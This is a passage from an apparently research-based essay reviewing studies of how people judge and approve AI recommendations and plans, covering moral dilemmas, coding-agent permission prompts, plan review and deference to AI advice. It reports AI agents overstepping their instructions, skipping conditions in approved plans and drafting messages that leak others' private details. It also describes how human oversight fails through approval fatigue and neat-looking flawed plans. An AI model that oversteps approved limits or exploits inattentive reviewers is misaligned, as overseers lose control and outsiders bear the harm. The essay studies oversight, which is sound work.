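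These studies show that people expect AI to favour sacrifices and trust advisors less for recommending them, but they don't show that people would reject the recommendations. Myers and Everett asked how trustworthy the advisor was, and a reviewer can approve a plan from an AI they only moderately trust.

### AI in end-of-life decisions

In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying plan approval because they asked about the decision itself, which they distinguish from whether a machine should make it. Their eight experiments had 5,837 participants in total. In the main story, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will probably never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on, and participants rate their moral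 approval from 1 to 7.

People approved more of turning off life support when a human did it than when a robot did, by 0.76 points among English speakers and 0.52 points in a Czech sample. Approval for keeping it on did not differ significantly between the human and the robot. Both samples approved more of turning it off than of keeping it on, so the robot received less approval than the human for the choice people tended to prefer.

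In three of the experiments, one doctor or AI made a recommendation and another doctor or AI made the decision. One team resembled ordinary oversight, with an AI recommending that life support be turned off and a human doctor reviewing and accepting the recommendation. The first two of these experiments compared this team with a fully automated team and an all-human team. Approval for the all-human team was 0.57 points higher in Finland, and 0.77 points higher among English speakers, than the average for the two teams that relied on an AI's recommendation. Approval was lower than for the all-human team even when a human doctor made the final decision on the AI's recommendation. In the third experiment, approval also fell as AI took over more of the process, but only when the team turned off life support.

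People can welcome a computer's advice in general, as Bigman and Gray found, and still approve less of a decision to let someone die if an AI recommended it. But participants in the team experiments judged a decision that others had made, and did not have to review the prognosis themselves.

The stricter judgment of AI shrank or disappeared in some conditions:

- *Keeping the patient alive.* In the experiments that did not describe anyone's competence, people approved about equally of humans and machines that kept life support on.
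- *Equal competence.* When the story described both the human and the robot as precise and respected by colleagues, the gap for turning off life support fell to 0.15 points, which was not significant. However, a gap of 0.47 points then appeared for keeping it on.
- *A request from the patient.* In another experiment, a conscious, terminally ill patient asked to die. The difference was no longer significant when the doctor withdrew a respirator, but people still preferred the human for a lethal sedative, risky pain relief or never starting treatment.

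The paper's abstract states the last result more broadly, saying that the gap disappears for active euthanasia. The detailed results support this only for withdrawing the respirator, and even there the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.7 points, so it would be safer to say that the researchers did not detect a gap in that case.

The competence result suggests that some people object to the AI's decision because they doubt its prognosis. Laakasuo and colleagues note that turning off life support by mistake kills the patient, while keeping it on by mistake leaves time to reconsider, so someone who doubts the AI would prefer to keep it on. In their last experiment, which involved only AI, approval rose when the system had a better record or could explain its decision. An improvement of about 12 percentage points in accuracy made up for the lack of an explanation. Both effects were small,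 and explainability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval.

Sounding competent may help too. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which chatbots used either a warm or a competent style. In the most serious situations, people credited the competent chatbot with more moral agency, especially when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. That could mislead a reviewer, because a more intelligent AI is not necessarily a more moral one, as Myers and Everett (2026) argue in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*. The scheduling AI could forecast waiting times very accurately and still give too little weight to the two late diagnoses.

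### Innocence, consent and fairness

People may also object to a machine's plan because of who bears the harm. In the rescue experiments of *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a lifeguard can save either an innocent fisherman or the two drunken motorboaters who hit his boat. In the first experiment, with 216 participants, approval for a robot lifeguard saving the fisherman was about one point higher on a seven-point scale than for it saving the boaters. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not significant.

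The same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. But when everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame for the accident, people preferred the robot to save the larger number. The extra strictness towards robots was less stable than the preference for saving the innocent. In a version with only one boater and one innocent fisherman, people strongly preferred to save the fisherman but judged robots and humans the same way.

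People judged a rescue drone more harshly for saving the boaters only when the story described it as having human-like intelligence. An AI agent that makes its own plans is closer to the intelligent drone.

Consent raises a similar issue. Laakasuo and colleagues describe their earlier experiments, in which people judged nurses whose patients refused medication. People approved about equally of a human nurse who forced the patient to take it and one who respected the refusal, but they approved of a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. Reviewers may therefore object to the hospital plan if they think the 400 patients should have a say in whether their scans are postponed. The AI could address this objection by asking patients whether they are willing to wait.

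Kneer and Viehoff (2025) studied conflicts between fairness and total welfare, such as how to allocate scarce medical treatment. Participants were more likely to want the fair option, even with lower total welfare, when an AI was deciding than when a human was. Kneer and Viehoff call this an "agent-type value fork", meaning that people think the right choice depends on whether a human or an AI is making it. A reviewer with this attitude could reject the scheduling AI's plan as unfair to the 400 patients even if the forecast were correct.

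### How both views can be right

The two views partly answer different questions. One concerns whether people dislike a machine's involvement or dislike sacrifices, and the other concerns whether a sacrifice counts less against a machine than against a human. A simple model separates these effects:

trust = a − m × machine − s × sacrifice + k × (machine × sacrifice)

"Machine" is 1 for an AI and 0 for a human, and "sacrifice" is 1 if the advisor recommends it and 0 otherwise. The penalty for being a machine is m, the penalty for recommending a sacrifice is s, and k is the part of the second penalty that people waive for machines. With invented values of a = 5, m = 0.6, s = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the ratings are:

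| | Rejects the sacrifice | Recommends the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| AI | 4.4 | 4.1 |

In the second study by Myers and Everett, participants trusted both humans and AIs less for recommending the sacrifice. In cases where the harm was a means to the result, and after allowing for agreement, trust fell by 0.5 points for the human and 0.3 for the AI. People therefore penalised the AI less, but they still trusted the AI that recommended the sacrifice least of all.

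The trolley experiments in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* show the penalty for being a machine separately from the penalty for trading harm for results. In the switch case, people judged the AI more harshly than the human, but whether the agent diverted the trolley made little difference. In the footbridge case, people condemned pushing the man more than doing nothing, but they did not judge the AI more harshly than the human.

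People can also rate the same advisor differently on different measures. *Innocence over utilitarianism* cites an experiment by Starr and colleagues (2021) in which people found a robot advisor more trustworthy and reliable when it recommended the sacrifice, yet considered human advisors more ethical than robots when both advised against it. People may call a robot reliable because it does what they expect of it, even if they think a good person would do something else. Blame can differ from both trust and ethical ratings, since some people refuse to blame a machine at all.

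### Where the studies still conflict

The model does not remove every disagreement. In the mine-train experiments, the robot usually received at least as much leniency for the sacrifice as the human did, so k was zero or positive. In the coma experiments, the robot lost approval for ending a life but not for preserving one, so k was negative. Three differences between the stories could explain why k differs.

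The first is how certain the results are. They are certain in the mine-train story, but participants in the coma story have to rely on a prognosis. The gap for turning off life support shrank when participants knew that the robot was competent. A real plan is like the coma story in this respect, because its benefits are forecasts.

The scenarios also differ in the alternative to causing harm. The mine robot can only do nothing, which people often find hard to excuse. In the other cases, the machine can keep a patient on life support, which is a form of care, or rescue the fisherman. People seem to stop being lenient toward machines when there is a respectable alternative, as there is for most real plans.

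Finally, the victims have different claims to protection. The miner on the side track is a stranger who happens to be in the way. The coma patient is in the doctor's care, and the fisherman did nothing to cause the accident. The 400 patients are more like the coma patient, since the hospital has already promised them a scan.

On all three counts, the hospital plan is closer to the cases in which people judge machines more strictly. But a reviewer who compares a harmful plan with a cautious one from the same AI applies the machine penalty m to both, so in the model only s − k separates them. With the invented values, this is 0.3 points, which a modest difference in the promised benefit could outweigh.

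## The view that reviewers approve without weighing the harm

The first two views assume that the reviewer has seen the harm and must decide how much to hold it against the machine. A third view is that many reviewers approve a plan without noticing the harm, because they skim it or don't understand what it would do. If so, P(notice) in the formula is low, and people's attitudes to machines that cause harm have little effect on approval.

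Suppose strict reviewers object to 60% of the harms they notice in plans like the hospital's, and lenient reviewers object to 30%. If both groups notice 90% of the harms, a harmful plan has a 46% chance of passing under strict reviewers and a 73% chance under lenient ones. If both notice only 15%, the chances rise to 91% and 95.5%, so it makes little difference which group reviews the plan.

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents may ask for approval dozens of times a day.

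### Approving by habit

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the first post, Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after clicking "approve" many times.

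Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. A better test is to show users a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

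To block the command, a tester had to notice the danger and object to it, so the 13.6% block rate estimates the chance that a tester did both. If everyone who noticed the danger blocked the command, the chance of noticing was about 14%. It may have been higher, because the testers were not working on their own projects and some may have seen the danger without caring about it. The decline during sessions fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at random times, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

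Anthropic was also justifying its decision to make "auto mode" the default for most users. In this mode, an AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. This checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic was more cautious in the earlier post, where it reported that the checker had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It called switching to the checker "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

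Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

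Even reading an approval prompt carefully may not reveal the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

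People do much better when the prompt describes the consequences in plain words. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time, although they spent only about eight seconds on each action. Their decisions also varied with the action: 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read their bank transactions and 21% let it announce their trip in public.

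The two experiments differed in how often a bad action came up, as well as in wording. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were out of bounds, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones. A hospital manager who approves AI plans every week might read plain descriptions like those in Yan's experiment, but would probably see harmful plans about as rarely as the testers saw dangerous commands.

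### Wrong plans that look right

A plan gives the reviewer more information than a single command, but this helps only if people can tell a good plan from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulation. The researchers had chosen three tasks where the assistant's plan was flawed and three where it was correct.

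About half of the participants could edit the plan, and the others had to take it as written. In each of these groups, about half then supervised the agent step by step, while the rest let it run automatically. All participants answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Where the table gives a range, it covers supervised and automatic execution:

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (1–5) | Trusted the plan as written | Correct result, plan as written | Quality of the plan after editing | Correct result, plan open to editing |
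|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 80–89% | 0% | 2.3–2.4 | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 79–89% | 72–78% | 2.9 | 66–75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 90–97% | 42–44% | 2.7–2.9 | 36–52% |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 | 94–97% | 89–95% | 4.3–4.8 | 75–82% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 84–87% | 91–98% | 4.6–4.8 | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 81% | 6–23% | 4.6–4.7 | 3–22% |

On average, 87% of participants who could not edit the plan trusted it, whether it was flawed or correct. Their trust therefore gave almost no information about the plan's quality.

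Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem, although 104 of the 121 who could do so changed at least one. Editing improved the currency plan a little and made the three correct plans worse. In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request.

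He and colleagues suggest that the wrong plans were convincing because they looked well organised. Each had numbered steps and sub-steps, and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in the same step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Even a reader who compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. The explanation is untested, because the researchers did not include badly organised plans for comparison.

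Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The credit card plan had a low quality score, but the agent still got the right result about three-quarters of the time. The clearest failure was the currency exchange, where at least 80% of participants trusted a plan that never worked as written. Newer agents would make fewer errors of this kind, but their plans probably read at least as well. Participants also reported their trust in the plans instead of approving them, and the errors affected only the user.

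The hospital's reviewer would face a similar difficulty. They could easily check that the plan covers the emergency department, the scanners and the 400 patients, but checking the forecast of two late diagnoses would require data and calculations that the plan may not include.

### How developers review plans

For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents, most of them at large software companies. Six skimmed the agent's plans, limited their time on them or skipped them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result later. One of these five spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the finished code line by line.

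Others rely on the plan and check less afterwards. One of the ten barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the idea in the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same company. Several treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and they put real effort into drafting plans with the agent. Participants rarely watched the agent while it worked, and one said, "I don't care what it does in between."

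Either habit can allow harm. Developers who rely on the plan need the agent to follow it, and those who skim it need a later check that can still prevent the damage. A hospital may not have such a check if late diagnoses surface after a year.

Felder and colleagues tested how closely agents follow approved plans. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and one with an editor that the researchers had built. Agents then carried out the approved plans without supervision. Of the changes that developers had requested and that had made it into the plans, agents carried out 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 with the researchers' editor. One change that an agent skipped with the ordinary plan mode was a final check of the work against every requirement.

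Suppose the hospital's reviewer notices the late diagnoses and approves the plan on condition that patients with worrying symptoms keep their appointments. If the agent then drops that condition, the harm returns despite the careful review. The formula does not cover this case because it only describes what happens up to the approval.

Reviewers also have the most trouble in areas they don't know. Some developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study trusted the agent because they lacked the knowledge to check it. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. In the *Waypoint* interviews, one plan was impossible because of a network restriction that only another team had documented. Harm to outsiders often falls in areas the reviewer doesn't know. The head of an emergency department knows what long waits do to patients but may not know why a doctor ordered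 a particular follow-up scan.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this gets worse with time. People who hand over more of their work get less practice at it and lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is uncertain how quickly people lose the skill of reviewing plans.

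### The case that plans get more scrutiny

The strongest argument against this view is in the same company data, where Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. Users who reject plans that often are not approving them by reflex, so the tester study may be weak evidence about how people review plans.

Research on developers supports the reply. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers focus their supervision on the planning stage to save effort later. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, finds that experienced developers control agents through planning and active supervision. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction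 Problem* (2026) points out that plans also give reviewers more information than the one-line commands in most permission prompts.

But rejection rates differ between tools. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of HULA, another coding agent, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. More importantly, reviewers may have rejected plans for being unhelpful rather than harmful, and Anthropic does not break down the 39% by reason. In the bookmark experiment, reviewers using the ordinary plan mode made 54 comments and requests. The largest group, 12, concerned the presentation of the plan, and 11 asked for clarification. Seven corrected or added something the software should do, and six asked for tests or other evidence. In the *Hedwig* survey, respondents worried most about subtle bugs, losing their own understanding of the code, security holes and outdated information.

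These are all sensible things for a developer to check, and some protect other people, since a security hole can expose customers' data. But a reviewer could check them all without asking whether the plan leaves anyone worse off. The bookmark tasks had no obvious victim, so they don't show whether the developers would have noticed one.

Frequent rejection may delay a harmful plan without stopping it, because developers can send a plan back for changes. Suppose reviewers reject 39% of plans for reasons unrelated to the harm, and the agent fixes those problems but leaves the harm in. The plan would then need an average of about 1.6 submissions (1/0.61) to get approved.

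### Harm to people outside the task

One experiment did include harm to other people, although its participants reviewed messages instead of plans. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) gave 300 Americans one of six situations in which they had to write a message or a social media post. Each participant wrote a draft, then read an AI agent's version and said which they preferred or whether both were good. The researchers had picked agent drafts that revealed sensitive information. In two of the situations, that information was about someone else: a job candidate's traumatic experience and details of a therapy patient's recovery.

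The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen between their own draft and the agent's. They then listed the sensitive details in the agent's draft and asked participants how harmful it would be to reveal each one. By participants' own ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the drafts they had written. The rate would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's. Only 28.3% of participants belonged to a group that chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Most others cited qualities such as a personal tone or catchy wording.

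This evidence comes closer than the Claude Code data to separating harm that reviewers missed from harm they thought was justified. Many participants favoured a draft and then rated its contents as harmful once someone pointed them out, so they probably had not weighed that harm against the better writing. But the main figures combine all six situations, and in most of them the agent exposed the user or an employer, so they don't show whether people are more or less alert to harm to a stranger.

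A similar experiment with plans could answer that question. Reviewers would judge plans from their own field during ordinary work. Each plan would have three versions that promise the same benefit: one that harms nobody, one that damages the reviewer's own project and one that harms outsiders. If reviewers rejected 39% of the harmless plans and 42% of those that harmed outsiders, the harm would account for only three percentage points of the 42%.

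After each decision, the researchers would ask the reviewer who might be worse off under the plan. The share of reviewers who named the victims would estimate P(notice). Among those reviewers, the share who had objected because of the harm would estimate P(object | notice). The researchers would also need to follow rejected plans through revision to see whether the version reviewers finally approved still harmed the same people.

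## Do people follow AI advice they say they distrust?

A reviewer can notice the harm in a plan and still approve it because the AI recommended it. Participants in Myers and Everett's studies reported trusting AI moral advisors less than human ones. If people act on that distrust, an AI's recommendation should rarely settle a reviewer's doubts, and P(object | notice), the probability that a reviewer who notices the harm will object, should stay high.

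For decades, psychologists have studied how people use advice from machines, mostly on forecasts and estimates. Some studies find algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment even when the algorithm does as well or better. Others find algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Newer experiments use moral advice from language models, and several record both what people think of the advisor and what they do after receiving its advice.

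### Abandoning a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each student had ranked among their classmates. The model also predicted each student's rank from the same facts. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

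Before choosing, participants saw how the model had done on 15 students, how the human had done, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model beat the human, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task where human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

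Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster from 1 to 5. In the first study, where the human forecaster was the participant, people who had seen no results rated the model 3.04 and themselves 2.70 on average. Those who had seen both sets of results rated the model 2.63 and themselves 2.66. Most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human, so they relied on the model less than their ratings would suggest.

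People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, although they moved the forecasts by less than five percentiles on average. In a later study in the same paper, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people used the model.

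Many coding agents give users similar control by letting them edit a plan before accepting it. Nobody has tested whether being able to edit a plan makes people more willing to accept it, but a hospital reviewer who can change the number of postponed scans from 400 to 380 might accept the rest of the plan more readily, even though the change hardly affects the harm.

### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then learned that either "an algorithm" or other participants had estimated 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the advice:

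weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds and the advice is 163. The weight of advice is 0 if they stay at 143 and 1 if they move to 163. A final guess of 152 gives 9/20, or 0.45. The average was 0.45 for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people, which corresponds to a final guess of 149.

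The gap also appeared in tasks that seem less suited to a machine. When people predicted the chart positions of songs, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and human advice a weight of 0.21. When they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another, the weights were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for humans. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

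These findings conflict less with algorithm aversion than they seem to. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human. Both teams therefore found that people start out willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues also showed that people lose confidence in it after seeing its mistakes.

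The preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, instead of another person's. Professionals who make national security forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. An experienced hospital manager might likewise resist an AI's forecast more than a layperson would, sometimes mistakenly.

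### What decides the direction

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It covers 163 of them, with 82,078 participants, and finds that the direction depends on two things: whether people think the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether they think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these average effects after the researchers removed eight outliers. They are values of d, as in the mine-train studies, and a positive number means that people preferred the AI:

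| | Little need for personal attention | Much need for personal attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than a human | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable than a human | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred the AI in only one of the four cells. MIT Sloan's summary of the research places predicting a product's sales in that cell. Results vary widely even there. The researchers expect 80% of similar studies to find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion to the AI.

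The hospital plan combines two kinds of task. Forecasting waiting times seems suited to a machine, while deciding whose scan can wait depends on each patient's history. A reviewer might therefore trust the 30% forecast and doubt the choice of patients. But the plan presents the 400 patients as a group, which may make the choice seem to depend less on individual histories than it does.

People affected by a decision may see it differently from the reviewer. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies of job applicants and employees. On average, people rated decisions as less fair and trusted them less when an algorithm was involved. The patients whose scans the hospital postpones are in a similar position to these applicants and employees, but they do not get to approve the plan.

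Researchers have also tried to reduce people's aversion to algorithms, usually to get them to use accurate ones. Across 32 experiments, *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) found that changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 compared with 0.23 for all methods together. The paper suggests telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms. These methods don't depend on the advice being good, so they could also make a reviewer more willing to accept a bad plan.

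### Advice about sacrificing one person

Moral questions usually have no score to show whether the advisor was right. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer changed with the wording of the question. They kept three answers in favour and three against, and showed each participant one of them with either the switch or the footbridge dilemma. Half the participants read that the advice came from an AI chatbot, and the other half that it came from a "moral advisor".

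The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas. In the footbridge case, a majority favoured whichever option the advice recommended. Naming ChatGPT as the source made almost no difference. It slightly weakened the advice's effect in the footbridge case, but that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Participants did not seem to realise that the advice had influenced them. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. But the judgments participants said they would have made on their own differed according to which advice they had read.

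The experiment probably overstates how much such advice would influence an ordinary reader. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later name both the advisor and its recommendation. They planned this exclusion in advance to ensure that participants had understood the advice. But people who ignored the advice were more likely to fail the questions and be excluded, so the result describes people who had absorbed it.

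Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found a similar effect in two studies with 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more open to advice from either source, and their trust in AI did not explain this. A reviewer could thus defer to the scheduling AI because they lack self-confidence, even if they don't think highly of the AI.

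### Good reasons and no reasons

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) compares stated trust with behaviour most directly. Its three studies used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds a buyer who would pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the considerate option.

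In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. They were told it came from either ChatGPT or a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was considerate, but the two advisors influenced their judgments equally. Judgments differed by about 13 points between people who got selfish advice and those who got considerate advice.

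In the second study, 490 participants first judged a dilemma on their own and then asked an AI for advice on other problems. The researchers gave half of them a strong reason to distrust the AI by instructing it to give useless answers. It told one participant, who had asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, to try interpretive dance and potted plants. All participants then received sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma and judged that dilemma again.

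People who had received the useless answers trusted the AI much less than those who had received useful ones, and said they would be less willing to follow its advice. But selfish advice moved both groups' judgments about 18 points towards the selfish option, according to estimates from the paper's statistical model.

The third study, with 663 people, tested whether the arguments mattered. Everyone received a selfish recommendation, accompanied by reasonable arguments, only a restatement of the dilemma, or absurd arguments, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel undervalued. The recommendation without arguments moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Reasonable arguments did not significantly increase this effect. Absurd arguments moved people about 7 points the other way. Krügel's group also found, in an experiment published independently in 2026, that adding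 a short justification to ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma did not make it more persuasive.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether an answer "seems good enough" and then defer to it. This would help explain why so many participants in He and colleagues' study trusted neatly written but flawed plans. It also suggests that people could defer more often as AI improves, even if better arguments have no effect on deference, because newer models give fewer of the obviously absurd answers that put people off.

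The stakes were low, though, and an 18-point shift doesn't necessarily change anyone's decision. A person who moves from 80 to 62 on the scale still prefers the considerate option. People might examine reasons more carefully when a plan could kill someone.

### Changing a decision to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied higher-stakes decisions in two simulations of drone warfare. At the start, they reminded participants that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rate their confidence.

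A robot then agreed or disagreed with each participant's answer. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but not that its advice was random. Participants never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a robot that was either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58.3% of the time and reversed the missile decision implied by their first answer 61.9% of the time. The robot's physical presence made no difference. The second experiment varied how human the robots on the screen looked. People trusted the most human-like robot slightly more than the least human-like one, and again changed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

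Following the robot was costly. Participants' first answers in the first experiment were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%. They did not give in blindly. Had they changed 58.3% of their answers regardless of which ones were correct, accuracy would have dropped to about 46%:

0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583 ≈ 0.46

They did better than that because they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They had also been more confident in the answers they kept after a disagreement (66 out of 100 on average) than in those they changed (49). People who had first seen civilians were less likely to switch than people who had first seen enemies, so the prospect of killing made some difference.

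In the hospital example, 60 of the 100 reviewers notice the late diagnoses and 30 object. If the AI repeated its recommendation and 58.3% of the objectors gave in, only about 12 or 13 would still object, and the probability that the plan passes would rise from 0.70 to about 0.87. This is probably too pessimistic, because the drone participants doubted their own memory, and a reviewer who objects on principle has no such doubt. A reviewer who only suspects that there would be more than two late diagnoses is much more like the drone participants.

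### Advice to cheat

Participants in the moral dilemmas and drone simulations had nothing to gain from either choice. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, studied advice that people could profit from. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reports paid from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, and one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average 3.5.

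Most participants first read advice that encouraged either honesty or cheating. Either another person or GPT-J, an early language model, had written it. Some participants knew which, while others knew only that the two were equally likely:

| Advice | Average reported roll |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 |
| Cheat, written by AI | 4.59 |
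| Cheat, written by a person | 4.58 |
| Cheat, written by AI, with the source disclosed | 4.61 |

Advice to cheat increased cheating, but advice to be honest did not reduce it. People who were not told the source of the advice guessed it no better than chance, and telling people that an AI had written the advice did not weaken its effect. Labeling a plan as AI-written may therefore do little to make a reviewer more careful.

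Leib and colleagues suggest that people use such advice to justify something they already want to do. Participants who had read the advice to cheat also rated over-reporting as more justifiable. A hospital manager whose performance depends on emergency waits would have a similar motive to accept the AI's recommendation. If so, a warning in the plan might restrain that manager less than a recommendation encourages them.

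### How well distrust predicts behaviour

These experiments show that people can rate an AI as less trustworthy and still follow its advice, but some ratings were still related to what people did. In the drone simulation, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their decisions to match its advice, although they rated it after the task and may have been trying partly to make sense of their own choices. In the forecasting studies, lost confidence in the model statistically accounted for much of people's reluctance to bet on it. Beliefs about competence may therefore predict behaviour better than general trust in AI does.

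People also do not always treat AI better than they say they do. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that the preference for AI was stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. Dietvorst and colleagues found that some people rated the model as highly as themselves and then bet against it.

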